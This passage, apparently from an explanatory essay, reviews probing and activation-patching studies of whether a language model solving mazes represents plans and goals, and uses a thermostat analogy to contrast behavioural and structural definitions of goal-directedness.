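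Other probes tested for plans. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about it and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The probes predicted the first five moves correctly in up to 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the activations contain some information about later moves, but not much that a probe can read.

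The evidence is weakest on whether these representations affect what the model does. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choice of move only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They leave open whether the decoded map causes the model's behaviour. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes more tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

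Results depend on the type of probe, which is another reason not to conclude much from the failure of Rajcic and Søgaard's probes. In 11 by 11 mazes, the simplest type identified 39.1% of squares, while a more flexible one identified 75.7%.

### Why the thermostat's behaviour reveals so little

Suppose identical thermostats, following the same policy, control the heating in two houses. One house loses 0.25 kW for each degree of difference between the inside and outside temperatures, and the other, which is draughty, loses 0.35 kW. In ordinary weather, both thermostats keep their rooms comfortable. Nobody could tell from the policy which house a thermostat came from, so the policy can't contain the rate at which the house loses heat.

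The best time to start heating a house before a cold night depends on how fast the house cools. Unlike a simple thermostat, a controller that always starts at the best time must have that information, even if it only looks up stored answers. Someone could estimate the rate of heat loss by giving the controller different forecasts and noting when it turned the heater on.

The more varied the tasks at which a system succeeds, the more we can conclude about the information inside it, which brings behavioural and structural definitions closer together. For very capable systems, a structural definition that required only accurate information about the world would agree with a good behavioural test, but one that required internal search would still exclude the stored controller. To find out whether a system searches, or what it would pursue without instructions, researchers have to look inside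 it or make further assumptions about how training shaped it.

For a thermostat, even the first step fails, because keeping a room near 20 °C in ordinary weather requires so little information.
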